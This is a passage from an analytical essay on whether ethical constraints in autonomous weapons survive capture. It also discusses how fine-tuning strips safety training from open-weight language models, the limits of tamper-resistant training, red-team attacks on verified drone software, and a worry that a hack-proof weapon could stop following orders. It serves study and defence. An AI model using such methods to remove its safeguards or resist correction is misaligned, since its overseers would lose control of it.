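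They wrote a simplified version of this story in formal logic. One program obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs. Another records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any. The robot also has the information that selling drugs would raise the money, that this is illegal, and that its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each program passes an ethical check on its own, but together they oblige the robot to do something forbidden. A theorem prover, software that searches for logical proofs, found the contradiction when given all the statements together. The substrate could then refuse to install the new program.

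A check like this could be useful in a weapon, because two updates together might allow an unlawful attack that neither would allow alone. For example, one might widen the list of targets and the other might relax a rule of engagement.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the thieves' "trivial re-engineering" is "simply not possible" in a robot with an ethical substrate, but they don't explain what prevents someone from replacing the whole operating system. A paper reproduced in the lecture slides of Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, describes a robot's basic layer that "could neither be removed nor modified". This is an assumption about an idealised robot that nobody tested on a real one.

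Building the ethical constraint into the operating system makes it harder to remove, because the robot's other programs need an operating system to run. But an operating system is software, so the holder can still erase it and install another. The difficulty depends on whether a substitute exists. If the manufacturer added an ethical layer to a common operating system, the holder can install the common version, but if the whole system was written for one weapon, the holder may have to rewrite much of it.

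As of 2015, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had not built such a layer themselves. Their working system ran its ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, so most actions never passed through it. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of military or healthcare robots.

### AI that locks guns

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the idea to firearms. It describes how the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, might have gone differently. An AI would have detected that the rifle was in the gunman's car and locked it when he tried to use it in the car park. Police guns would have had the same AI, which would have let officers fire.

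They ran one simulation of each decision. Their software treats killing an innocent person as wrong because it prevents them from reaching any of their future goals. It locks the gun if it can prove that a shot would do this and can't prove that an exception applies. The exception is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts with both good and bad effects. Roughly, the act must not be forbidden in itself and must do enough good overall. Whoever acts must not intend the harm or use it as a means to the good, and must wish that the act weren't necessary. In the second simulation, this doctrine permits a shot that kills the attacker and saves four police officers.

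On an Apple laptop, the theorem prover took less than a second to prove that the gunman's weapon must lock, and three seconds to prove that the police weapon must not. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that the simulations are simple, and they hadn't optimised the software. Three seconds is a long time for an officer under fire, but a faster computer could shorten it. A harder problem is that the AI has to know what the person holding the gun intends. Bringsjord and colleagues list this as a requirement, and their proofs assume the AI already has this knowledge.

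They also anticipate the objection that "AI in weapons can be discarded by hackers". They reply that they plan to bring a robot's ethics "down to an immutable hardware level", and see no reason why this couldn't work for weapons too. They call the challenge "very real" and leave the longer discussion it needs for later. One of the two works they cite in support is the 2015 chapter, which is mostly about operating systems.

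Taken literally, immutable hardware would be something like a chip whose rules are permanently set at the factory. Neither a hacker on the radio link nor a mechanic with a laptop could rewrite them. But someone with the tools to work on the hardware could replace the chip, or bypass it and drive the actuators directly. Guns are especially vulnerable to this because they can fire without a computer.

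A rule fixed in a chip can't be changed without replacing the chip, so this method wouldn't work for Arkin's rules of engagement, which change with each mission. Even rules that rarely change may need correcting. If governments adopted the new protective emblems that Hinck and colleagues suggest, weapons already in service wouldn't be programmed to spare a hospital that displayed one. The manufacturer would have to recall every weapon and replace its chip, and if the manufacturer can do that, a well-equipped captor probably can too.

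Designers could build a few lasting rules into a chip, such as a ban on attacking anything that bears a Red Cross, and keep the rest in software. But the chip would still depend on recognition software that the holder could alter.

Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that AI connected to sensors across a city could stop attacks with guns that never had any AI in them, by noticing armed men on their way and stopping them. The rifles used in the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, for example, were sold legally in Slovakia, then modified and smuggled into France. Paris might be able to install such a system, but an army that has lost a drone can't install one in enemy territory.

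### Software with a mathematical proof

Engineers usually test a program in some of the situations it might encounter. In formal verification, they write an exact specification of what the program should do and prove that it does so in every situation the specification covers. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. It has about 10,000 lines of code. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, its proofs guarantee that no program running on it can change data without permission. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the proofs took about 480,000 lines and 11 person-years of work, compared with two person-years to design and write the kernel. Proofs like this should take less work now that AI can write many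 of them.

DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tried to make military vehicles much harder to hack. The researchers worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. At each stage, a red team of professional hackers with full access to the designs and source code attacked the vehicles.

| Stage | Red Team's starting point | Result |
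|---|---|---|
| Original software | Six weeks to study each vehicle | Took over the quadcopter in flight and broke into the helicopter within an hour |
| Phase 1 | Six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio | Failed |
| Phase 2 | Full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera software | Destroyed the camera software but couldn't get any further |
| Phase 3 | Malicious software in the helicopter's camera, and more on a device plugged in during maintenance | Could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

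The researchers didn't have to verify all the code. They rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, and kept the untrusted programs in a sealed-off partition. The Red Team repeated its attack on the helicopter while it was flying with people on board. DARPA (2025) reports that nobody has hacked the system since.

Phase 3 matters most for machine ethics because the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides the helicopter's other software to keep it inside a set area. Like an ethical constraint, the geofence ran on the aircraft and blocked some actions the other software might attempt. Fisher and colleagues report that it worked even against a "turncoat maintenance person loading malware". Maintainers have routine access to weapons, so a constraint that a hostile maintainer could not defeat would be an advance on the flight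 limits in consumer drones.

But that maintainer only plugged something in. The researchers ruled out attackers who could open the aircraft and work on its electronics, and they assumed the hardware was correct. They concentrated on remote attacks because one remote attacker can hit many vehicles at once. This was a sensible choice for DARPA, but it leaves out an attacker who captures the aircraft and has a laboratory to work on it.

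The proofs about the kernel have the same gap. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the hardware is "not to be tampered with" and runs within its normal operating conditions. The main proof also starts only after the kernel has loaded correctly, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Someone who holds the weapon may be able to break these assumptions. If they get it to start with different software, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the program the weapon is running.

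Assumptions can also fail without an attacker. The computer scientist John Regehr stress-tested a range of compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, and found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues explain that these bugs were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its description of the hardware, and that the proof relied on both being correct. The errors Regehr found in every other compiler did not turn up in CompCert's verified core.

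A geofence is easy to specify because the aircraft is either inside the line or outside it. Engineers could write similarly precise specifications for parts of Arkin's governor. They could prove that no command to fire reaches the weapon unless the governor has permitted it, and try to prove that an operator's order to stop always takes precedence. The second proof would fail on Arkin's override formula as written, exposing the formula's flaw. But no proof about the governor can show that the camera recognised the hospital. The HACMS approach works where the software's structure is enough to enforce a rule, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

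Even perfect verification would leave the owner in charge. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues built much of the HACMS aircraft software. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, they assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user can do with a military drone, but an ethical constraint is meant to impose such limits. They also saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make a drone fail.

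A 2016 post on the Oxford politics blog raises the opposite concern, that a weapon that kept learning in the field and was almost impossible to hack might start to choose which orders to follow, and people would struggle to regain control. The post exaggerates HACMS, whose tools helped engineers write secure code but did not produce a weapon that rewrites itself. But the concern applies to any weapon secured so well that its owners can't correct it.

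Defence companies are still developing the technology. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing software for controlling several drones inside a secure partition on seL4, and the drones completed an autonomous surveillance mission in simulation.

### Training that resists retraining

A neural network's constraint might be spread over millions of learned numbers, called weights, with no separate program to delete. People usually remove it by fine-tuning the network, which means training it a little more on examples of the behaviour they want.

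Fine-tuning can undo safety training because that training tends to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can then restore the hidden abilities.

Most of the research on preventing this concerns language models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers are in much the same position as an army that has lost a weapon, because strangers have the whole system and plenty of time. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to solve the problem by including the attack in the training. Their method, called TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have achieved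 less. In simplified form, it minimises

*λ*₁ × (harmful ability after the simulated attack) + *λ*₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the importance of each goal. The second term is necessary because a model full of random noise would resist tampering perfectly and be useless.

When Tamirisa and colleagues used the first term to train the model to maximize the attacker's error, the model resisted only the first few steps of the attack. Training it to keep its predictions about the dangerous material as uncertain as possible throughout the attack worked better.

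"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a handful. The paper applied TAR both to restricting dangerous knowledge and to refusing harmful requests, which is the closer match to a weapon that blocks an unlawful attack.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Attackers don't have to use the methods that a defender trained against, so first results can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

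O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. Before training models with 6.9 billion weights, they removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version they deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data, and in another they used a second program to pick out some harmless ones to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

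The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the material that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a state laboratory could keep going for months. The result is therefore better evidence of how filtering would hold up against a thief or a small armed group than against a state.

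The team also fine-tuned the models on harmless general text unrelated to biological weapons. One of the main rival safeguards quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked knowledge of such weapons. An army could run into this problem without any enemy involvement. Retraining a drone to recognise vehicles in snow might accidentally weaken its learned restraint, so the army would have to test that restraint again after every update.

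Even after filtering, the models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example in a passage from a scientific paper. Adding another safeguard helped, but nothing the team tried could withstand fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Teaching the models false biology didn't help much.

Filtering training data works as well as it does because a language model can be useful without learning how to make a virus more infectious. But a weapon's purpose, finding and striking targets, is also what makes it dangerous. It would attack an ambulance using the same abilities it uses to attack an armoured vehicle, so the developers can't leave them out. They could leave out pictures of ambulances, but then the weapon wouldn't recognise the vehicles it was supposed to spare. It might hold fire because its confidence was low, or mistake the ambulance for an army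 lorry.

Limiting what a weapon is trained to recognise could still protect people in a few cases. A missile trained only to recognise warships can't pick out a person in a street, and it contains no rule that a captor could delete. The captor would have to train it to recognise people, but pictures of people are much easier to find than expert knowledge of dangerous viruses.

Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could wouldn't need to tamper with the protected one. That assumption holds for most people who might want a leading language model, but for far fewer of those who might want recognition software small enough to run on a cheap drone. An army that already builds its own autonomous drones has such software, and can put it in a captured weapon in place of the original.

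## Can a weapon be made useless without outside permission?

Every safeguard described so far, whether a program, a chip or a set of trained weights, is entirely inside the weapon. Someone who captures the weapon therefore has the rules, the cameras and the computer that works out whether it may fire, which is everything they need to get it to permit firing. Designers could instead make the weapon require outside permission, meaning a code, key or signal that it does not contain. A captor could then take the weapon apart without finding what was missing.

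Some cars have a built-in breathalyser and won't start for a drunk driver, but a thief who has the car also has the breathalyser and can disconnect it. An ignition key doesn't test the driver, but the thief doesn't get it by taking the car. Thieves can still start some old cars by bypassing the lock, so withholding the key only works if the lock blocks something the machine can't run without.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

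Permissive action links are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Their design is secret, but in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, pieced together what he could from public documents.

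Locks were first put on US nuclear weapons because of concern about America's allies, according to *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004). Only the president could legally authorise the weapons' use, but many were kept in countries whose own forces might seize them. In 1974 the army and air force of either Greece or Turkey apparently had a stand-off over some. Others were close to the West German border, where Soviet tanks might overrun them early in a war. Bellovin describes the threat as "physical capture of the devices", which makes these locks the closest precedent for protecting a captured autonomous weapon.

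The US military strongly opposed locks on nuclear weapons at first. Officers resented the idea that they couldn't be trusted, and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. The generals later accepted the locks because they could then keep nuclear weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

Taking the lock apart doesn't reveal how to arm the weapon because, in Bellovin's words, "the vital secret isn't within the module". A captor could try to guess the code, which has 6 or 12 digits in recent models, but too many wrong guesses permanently disable the weapon. The number of guesses allowed isn't public. If it were ten, the chance of success would be

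10 / 10⁶ = 1 in 100,000 for a 6-digit code

10 / 10¹² = 1 in 100 billion for a 12-digit code

Without a limit, someone who entered one code a second would get through every 6-digit code in less than 12 days.

The captor could also try to bypass the lock. To prevent this, the designers put the lock deep inside the weapon, behind a tamper-resistant barrier, where it blocks a step that every use of the weapon requires. Bellovin likewise advises computer security engineers to find and block the "One True Mandatory Path." He reports that bypassing the early locks was difficult but possible, and that bypassing the newest type doesn't seem possible. But he admits that he doesn't know anything definite about how the locks work, and says he really hopes they "work as advertised."

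When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the coded locks and command system needed to use it. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons, so nobody found out how long its engineers would have needed to get past the locks.

The American locks spread slowly. Bellovin says that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974, and that half of the locks in use in 1981 were mechanical combination locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would never be without it. The Air Force later denied ever using such a code to enable a missile. Bellovin notes that this code controlled the missile's launch system, which is separate from the lock inside the warhead. The zeros didn't surprise him, because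 the Pentagon was very worried that a fault or a procedural mistake would stop it from using its weapons. An owner with that worry can simply set a useless code, which is much easier than tampering with the lock.

### Why drones are harder to lock

Drones cost far less than nuclear weapons, and armies use them in much larger numbers. The Hornet costs between $5,000 and $12,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. If a good lock added $500 to a $5,000 drone, a budget for 100,000 drones would buy only about 91,000. A commander might well prefer the extra 9,000 drones to having locks on all of them.

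Someone also has to get the right code to the right crew before every launch. Nuclear crews train for years for an order that may never come, but a drone crew may launch several times a day and have only minutes to hit a moving lorry. An army could simplify this by giving the whole brigade the same code, but then an enemy who captured one crew could unlock all of the brigade's drones.

Governments also keep nuclear weapons behind fences and would search urgently for a missing one, so in peacetime the lock may only have to resist tampering for days. The lock on a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines may have to last much longer, because nobody will come looking for the drone.

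The most serious problem is that ordinary explosives can go off without the drone's computer, so a captor can reuse the warhead without defeating any lock on the electronics. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, produces a nuclear explosion only if its parts work together very precisely, which gives designers a step to block.

A lock could still protect the software that makes the weapon autonomous. If the manufacturer encrypts the targeting software and the drone doesn't store the key, a captor gets an airframe, a motor and a bomb, but has to find another way to choose targets. Euromaidan Press reported in May 2026 that Russia had captured and taken apart a Hornet but hadn't obtained the software that makes it work. Russia claimed in December to have opened that software. If both accounts are right, the software remained protected for several months, though neither explains how.

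### Permission from a distance

A remote computer could give permission instead of a person entering a code. Vanderelst and Winfield considered one version, in which a robot would stop working if it failed a check with a secure server. But the robot's own software contacts the server and acts on the reply, so someone who can rewrite that software can remove the check. To prevent this, the server would have to supply something the robot can't work without, such as a key to its targeting software.

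Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes that a central authority issue machines with signed "ethics modules" for different activities. In Ashby's example, a robot that carries a gun, gives tax advice and drives on roads would need valid modules for gun law, the tax code and traffic rules. If one were missing, the robot would automatically lose the corresponding ability. It would also watch for invalid modules and, if it found one, alert the authorities and switch to a fail-safe mode.

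A digital signature would stop a thief from editing a module. But once the authority has delivered a valid module, it is stored on the robot, so a thief who took the robot would also get the permission unless the module expired. Ashby also concedes that these protections don't cover the robot's means of acting on the world. In a weapon, those include the actuators, which someone holding the weapon can drive directly.

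The modules wouldn't restrain a government much either. Ashby ties each one to the laws of a particular country and acknowledges that a module can contain any ethics, "good or bad". A state at war would presumably write and sign its own module on the rules of engagement.

The war in Ukraine provides a real example of remote permission. In January 2026 Russia was fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. The Insider reports that the link let operators control the drones in real time and made them resistant to jamming. Ukraine first had the signal blocked for anything travelling faster than 90 km/h. It then announced a list of approved terminals, described in *Countering russian drones*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. SpaceX began to disconnect the rest.

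Russian engineers could take apart a Starlink terminal, but it depends on a satellite network they didn't control. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines. However, Kolomychenko (2026), writing for Carnegie Politika, notes that Starlink can be replaced. The drones could still fly without it, so Russia didn't have to defeat SpaceX's controls if it could find another means of communication.

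Armies often most want autonomous weapons in places where jamming is likely to block a permission signal. An enemy can easily stop a weapon that shuts down when it loses contact, so designers have been trying to manage without radio. The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russian developers were putting fibre-optic cables into cheaper drones. A cable can carry permission and cannot be jammed, but it also lets a pilot steer the drone, which removes much of the need for autonomy. The Molniya drones that had no antenna could not have received permission after launch.

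### Kill switches and expiry dates

In June 2014 the militant group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment. It later used some of that equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. In response, the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain asked in his Scientific American essay *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* why a stolen tank should be easier to use than a stolen iPhone. iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple let owners disable their phones remotely.

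Zittrain acknowledged that a kill switch might fail when its owner needed it or, worse, that an enemy might hack it and disable weapons that nobody had stolen. Tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle. He suggested an expiry date instead. A tank or missile would stop working after a set date unless it received a coded renewal from a satellite, and renewals would arrive routinely until someone reported the weapon stolen.

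He told Popular Science, in *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, that an enemy who hacked such a system could at most keep a weapon working past its date. But the enemy could also disable the weapon by blocking its renewals. Schneier on Security's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) drew sceptical comments. One reader wrote that the best kill switch was a well-placed block of C4 explosive, and another pointed out that GPS jammers cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars.

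How much damage jamming does depends on when the weapon needs its permission.

| Design | If someone jams the signal | If someone steals the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Remote off-switch | The weapon keeps working | The thief can block the order to switch off |
| Expiry date with renewals | The weapon works until the date passes | The thief can use it until then |
| Constant permission | The weapon stops | The weapon stops when the owner withdraws permission |
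| Code entered before each launch | Nothing changes | The thief needs a new code for the next launch |

An expiry date affects a thief and a loyal unit that has lost contact in the same way. If renewals arrive every 30 days, a weapon stolen at a random moment will work for another 15 days on average, and so will the weapon of a besieged unit that loses the signal at a random moment. Shortening the period reduces the time equally for both. ISIS took the Mosul Dam about two months after it took the city, so a 30-day limit would have disabled any captured tanks fitted with it before the dam fell, provided that nobody had defeated the lock.

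*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for the chips that train AI models. Under this proposal, a chip could need an unexpired cryptographic licence even for general use, so an authority could turn it off by not renewing the licence. Renewal is much easier for chips in a data centre than for a tank in a siege, because the chips have reliable connections and their locations are known.

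Short licences might suit one-way attack drones better than tanks. A Hornet can fly for up to two hours, so its crew could load a two-hour licence just before launch, and jamming couldn't interfere with the licence. If the drone crashed without exploding, the licence would probably run out before its captors got it to a workbench. But the captors would control the drone's clock and the software that checks it, so the drone would have to erase the key to its targeting software when the time ran out, even after a crash.

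Zittrain claims only that breaking any of this would take time and effort, not that it would be impossible. He also told Popular Science that kill switches would do little about small arms, because the world already has so many.

### Erasing secrets before the enemy gets them

In April 2001, a US Navy crew had to destroy sensitive material by hand, a job meant for a tamper response, which is a device's automatic reaction to tampering. A Chinese fighter had collided with their EP-3 surveillance plane, forcing an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) reports that official investigators thought the roughly 40 minutes between the collision and the landing were plenty of time to destroy or throw out everything sensitive. But only one of the 24 people on board had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction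 drill.

The crew had no shredder, so they tore up paper by hand. The plane's axe was too blunt, so they stamped on laptops and bashed them against a desk, but the data could still be recovered. They threw some code material into the sea but left 16 cryptographic keys on board. They did erase the memories of the encryption devices, though the devices themselves survived.

The keys were the easiest loss to repair. The military retired that day's keys and replaced them within 15 hours, although a key for GPS data with 250,000 users worldwide took nearly two weeks. The software on the plane's two most sensitive computers was a more lasting loss, because nobody could change what China had already obtained. Similarly, an army that loses a drone can cancel a code it holds at headquarters but can't rewrite the ethical rules inside the drone.

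The plane also carried almost a month's worth of keys it didn't need for that flight. A drone's crew can avoid this mistake by loading permission for only one mission.

A drone has no crew on board to erase its software's keys, so it must detect its own capture. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes a coded safety switch that would disarm the weapon if non-combatants took it and make it self-destruct if hostile forces did. The weapon would have to distinguish between the two, even when damaged, which brings back the recognition problem that outside permission was supposed to avoid. If it mistook non-combatants for hostile forces, it could kill them by self-destructing. Erasing the keys is much safer, because a false alarm only disables the drone.

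Some Ukrainian drones may carry malicious software that attacks the equipment of whoever examines them. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* relays claims made in 2025 by a Russian project that trains drone operators. The project said that some of the software on captured drones damaged the examiner's computer and some blocked attempts to reprogram the drone. It said the most dangerous kind stayed hidden until Russians flew the drone, and then let Ukraine take control of it or find its new operators.

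The evidence is thin. A Euromaidan Press summary of an analysis by the Forbes writer Vikram Mittal traces it to a video and a social media post. The Russian project might have exaggerated to make its trainees careful, and Ukraine would benefit from the rumour even if only a few drones were infected. If the reports are accurate, the software could make reuse riskier at almost no cost per drone. But once examiners know about it, they can take precautions, as the Russian project was already advising.

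### When the supplier holds the switch

Zittrain considered three possible holders of a kill switch: the army that receives the weapon, the country that supplies it, and the United Nations Security Council. He expected the Council's members to veto most attempts to use the switch. He thought many buyers would go elsewhere if the supplier held the switch, though some would have no other willing supplier.

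A buyer can be vulnerable even when it is an approved user, as Ukraine found in October 2026. Its drones rely heavily on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and new speed limits began to cut them off. A Ukrainian corps cancelled some missions, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). The restriction was similar to the one Ukraine had welcomed against Russian drones in January.

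The disruption lasted more than a week, and commanders reported losing drones, according to Blann and Morton's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). President Trump said he hadn't ordered it, while Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Musk admitted the company had slowed the service over drone strikes, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026).

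A supplier can have the power to make a weapon useless without building in a kill switch. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that the Netherlands could open up the American fighter jet's software and install its own updates. He gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively. In *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, Trevithick (2026) calls the rumours of a secret F-35 kill switch completely unsubstantiated, but argues that the United States wouldn't need one.

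Most foreign F-35s get their software updates through an American-run network, which also carries the data that help pilots avoid enemy air defences. The jets also need a constant supply of spare parts. If the Netherlands broke into the software and the United States stopped sending parts, its jets would soon be grounded. Israel is the only country known to have negotiated the right to install its own software on the F-35 and operate it outside the network.

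An aircraft that needs spare parts from an outside supplier depends on that supplier's permission to keep flying, and no hacker can extract the parts from the aircraft's software. Withholding parts takes time to ground an aircraft, though, and it only works on machines that need a lot of maintenance, so it wouldn't stop a drone that makes a single flight.

European countries increasingly want weapons free of American export restrictions, according to WP Tech's *Europa stawia na broń bez ITAR. To bardzo niepokoi zbrojeniówkę z USA* (2026). During the Starshield disruption, the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point advertised its own drones and missiles without "hidden kill switches or remote vendor control" in *Most Western weaponry comes with a hidden catch* (2026). The company evidently thought the lack of outside control would appeal to customers.

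The same distrust has hindered the spread of nuclear locks. Pakistan worried that American lock technology would come with a hidden kill switch. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list suggested publishing an open-source design that any nuclear state could inspect, but Bellovin (2007) replied in *Open-source PAL* that he didn't think the idea would be fruitful.

Locks may also encourage governments to supply more weapons. Zittrain worried that kill switches would make arms transfers seem safer and so lead to more of them. If people who captured the weapons then learned to get around the switches, the world would be worse off than if nobody had installed them.

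### The person with the right code

A lock controls who can use a weapon, but not what they use it for. American nuclear safeguards focus on preventing the weapons' use before the president authorises it, according to War on the Rocks. Once the president gives the order, the locks no longer prevent use. At the time of Jacobson's (2018) interview with Blair for *Q&A*, no Cabinet member could curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. The president can also delegate that authority. Eisenhower gave it in advance to several front-line commanders, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data.

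An autonomous drone with a perfect lock would be useless to a thief, but an officer with the right code could send it to attack anyone, even a hospital. An ethical governor could stop a careless officer, but not a thief with a good laboratory.

An army could encrypt the governor and the targeting software together and keep the key elsewhere. A captor without the key could not remove the governor without losing the targeting software. The army would still have the key, however, and could remove the governor whenever it liked.

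Giving the key to an outsider would restrain the army only if the outsider paid attention to how the army used its weapons. SpaceX's slowdown came close to this, since Musk said the company acted because of drone strikes. But a speed limit affects lawful and unlawful strikes alike, and Ukraine's defence minister said the Starshield links mattered for logistics and communications as well as drones.

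A more precise check would require separate permission for each attack. *Humanitarian Algorithms* suggests a similar scheme, in which the weapon processes new coded keys for a specific target until it destroys the target or calls off the attack. If people outside the weapon issue those keys after looking at the target, they can refuse an unlawful attack, but the weapon then needs further human action to attack and so isn't autonomous. If the weapon generates the keys itself, it is again judging the target on its own, and a captor can change how it does so.

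## Is a removable constraint better than none?

None of these designs makes an ethical constraint permanent, so an army often has to choose between a removable constraint and none at all. A removable constraint could be worse than none, because the extra software might make it easier for an outsider to hijack the weapon and use it for their own purposes. Klincewicz makes the main argument for this worry.

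### Dennett's robots

His argument starts with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision and ignoring the rest. He illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot, R1, has to get a battery out of a room that also contains a bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. But the bomb is on the wagon too, and it destroys both the battery and R1.

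The engineers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of an action before taking it. R1D1 deduces that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is still deducing things like this when the bomb goes off. Their last robot, R2D1, can separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but it spends all its time identifying the irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off again.

Klincewicz thinks a weapon on a battlefield would have the same trouble on a much larger scale. If it examined every possible consequence of an attack, it would sit idle like the later robots. If it didn't, it would act as rashly as R1 and might kill civilians.

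Dennett's robots also had the advantage of being given symbols for "wagon" and "room" that already referred to the right things. A weapon has to solve the representation problem itself, which means connecting its symbols to the world through its own sensors, perhaps in a city where some fighters dress as civilians.

Klincewicz thinks engineers may solve both problems, at least approximately. He finds hybrid systems the most promising. In these, a fast network sorts information by relevance and passes the result to a program that reasons logically. But he expects any solution to be enormous, with separate search methods for different situations, for example a hostage situation and enemy troops in a dense forest. Because software that complex would have many bugs for hackers to exploit, he concludes that armies should never deploy such weapons.

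Software bugs can also kill people when no one has hacked the system, as they did in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Klincewicz is less concerned about these accidents because he expects armies to find and fix the bugs that cause them. He mainly fears that a criminal or terrorist group could take control of the weapon.

This is an argument against autonomous weapons in general. It does not support an autonomous weapon without a constraint, which by his reasoning would behave like R1.

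### Three objections he considers

One objection is that a weapon needs only better cameras and simple rules, like those in Arkin's governor. Klincewicz responds with Arkin's own simulation, which involves a convoy, a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. In Arkin's description, the drone has "discriminated" the convoy, and the governor's software can "assess" whether an attack is permissible. The rules are simple because the simulation takes both of these difficult tasks as already solved. On a real battlefield the weapon would have to perform them itself, which would bring back the complexity.

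Another objection is that better security could make hijacking rare. Armies might install something like antivirus software, or finish the security research before deploying the weapons. Klincewicz calls this wishful thinking. He argues that every computer system can be broken into and that every major military will employ professional hackers. He also thinks US policy calls for two things that conflict, weapons that rarely attack by mistake and weapons that resist tampering.

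He takes a weapon sealed off from all communication more seriously, and thinks it might suit a desert or the open sea, where conditions change little. But if it killed innocent people after everyone involved had acted lawfully and in good faith, he doesn't see how anyone could assign responsibility. In a note he adds that even a sealed weapon might need GPS or something similar, which would connect it to the outside world.

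### Does ethical software have to be so complex?

The argument's first step has weakened most since 2015. Most of the progress has come in machine learning, which Klincewicz largely left aside. Given a picture of Dennett's room, a current model that handles both images and text can identify that the bomb is on the wagon, without a hand-written rule about wagons or an instruction to ignore the walls.

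Combat is much harder than a puzzle about a wagon. *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Noto La Diega, 2018) describes a hypothetical scenario in which two children wave toy guns close to a soldier while their terrified mother chases them, shouting at them to stop. A machine might register only a person running towards two armed people. A good model would probably recognise the toys in a clear photograph, but a drone may have only a shaky infrared image and a second or two to decide.

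Developers of the leading models have had doubts too. Amodei (2026), who runs Claude's developer Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Models have improved a good deal since he wrote this in February. But the largest ones run in data centres, which a drone can't reach when the enemy is jamming its radio, so it has to use a smaller model.

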